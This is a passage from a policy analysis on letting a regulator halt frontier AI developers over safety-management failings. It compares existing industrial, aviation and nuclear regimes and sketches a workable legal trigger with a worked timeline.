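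Political misuse is a more serious worry. Sexton reports that the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models came after another company found a way around Fable's safeguards and alerted officials who had not taken part in earlier evaluations. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but received no such order. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) criticises the administration for using drastic powers without a coherent strategy.

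A power to halt developers over management could be even easier to abuse, because every large company has some overdue paperwork and an administration could choose to inspect the companies it dislikes. But Sexton argues that the White House already has an informal veto over releases. A law with clear limits might therefore leave the White House with less freedom than it has now, particularly since it had still not published its review framework in October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

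Anthropic suggests that the agency should have to go to court, act only on listed violations and treat equally capable models alike. These safeguards would not prevent selective inspections. Publishing a fixed inspection schedule and the results for every developer would at least make favouritism easier to spot.

One concern about competition is that strict rules protect large companies from small ones. When Anthropic published its proposals, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance. Applying the rules only above a high threshold would help. Ball and Ramakrishnan give $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development as an example. A start-up would still face a sudden burden when it reached the threshold.

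The other concern, that a halt sends customers to less careful rivals, is justified when those rivals are foreign companies that the regulator cannot reach. Keeping halts short and letting existing models stay on sale would reduce the damage. Among companies under the same law, a halt over bad management should have the opposite effect, because the careless developer loses business to companies that ran their tests.

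### How earlier regimes would probably respond

The table below applies the earlier regimes to the same facts, treating the missed tests and ignored audit finding as if they were similar failings at a plant, airline or reactor.

| Regime | Most likely response | Would existing operations stop? |
|---|---|---|
| US workplace law | A citation, possibly wilful, with a fine and a correction date | No |
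| Seveso directive | An inspection report with a deadline, then closer supervision or a fine | Probably not without a physical deficiency |
| British workplace law | An improvement notice requiring a working test schedule | No |
| US aviation law | An agreed remedy after January, then a fine after July | Probably not |
| US nuclear regulation | Extra inspections and written commitments | Only if the NRC lost confidence in the operator, as at Peach Bottom |
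| EU AI Act | A request for the test results, an evaluation of the model and perhaps a fine | Possible on paper, but unlikely if the model passed |
| California's SB 53 | A lawsuit over the broken promises, with up to $1 million per violation | No |
| FRONTIER Act | A fine of up to $1 million a day and a court order to run the tests | Not without an imminent catastrophic risk |

The precedents for stopping the existing model are weak, but those for blocking the October training run are stronger. The PSM rule, for example, can keep a new chemical plant from starting up while recommendations remain unresolved. A larger training run is arguably a new operation too, since it may create a model with abilities the company has never had to control.

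### What a workable trigger would need

A rule that lets a regulator limit a developer's activities over a management deficiency could combine elements from existing law:

| Element | Possible rule for AI | Existing support |
|---|---|---|
| Written criteria | The law lists the failings that count, such as a missed safety test | Romania's 2021 order lists grounds for prohibiting operation |
| Repeated or uncorrected failure | The company has received written notice and had 60 days to fix the fault | Under Article 19 of the Seveso directive, failure to act on an inspection report counts towards a prohibition |
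| Link to a severe hazard | The failing weakens a control against a listed catastrophic risk | The NRC grades findings by their importance for safety |
| Prompt review | An independent body reviews the order within days | The NTSB has five days to decide whether an FAA emergency order is justified |
| Conditions for lifting | The order states what the company must do | The FRONTIER Act requires this of emergency orders, and the NRC uses restart checklists |

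The written criteria should include a minimum testing schedule. If a developer were judged only on whether it kept its own promises, it could avoid the rule by promising one test every three years. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements for frameworks could set this schedule.

The link to a severe hazard needs the most careful drafting. The regulator should have to explain in writing how the failing could contribute to a catastrophe. In our example, because tests are late, the company could fail to notice that an upgrade had made the model able to break into power stations. The regulator would not have to prove that the model can do this. The FAA similarly judges violations by their foreseeable consequences.

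Suppose the regulator sends the developer a notice on 1 August, after the second missed test, and the developer does nothing for 60 days. On 1 October, the regulator bars it from upgrading the model, starting the larger training run or releasing a new model. The developer appeals to an independent panel, which does not have to decide whether the model is dangerous. Within a week, the panel confirms that the developer missed both tests, ignored the auditor and weakened a control against a listed risk.

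The company then runs the test, hires more testers and gives a named manager the authority to hold back upgrades. On 21 October it applies to have the order lifted. An outside assessor confirms the changes, and the regulator has 14 days to reply, as the FRONTIER Act would require for emergency orders. The training run starts by 4 November, at most about five weeks late, and customers have had a working model throughout. If the company had responded to the notice in August, the run would not have been delayed.

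If the test instead showed that the model could break into power stations, the regulator would have evidence of a hazard and could restrict customers' access as well. The company would have to hold back the new model until it had shown that its safeguards work.
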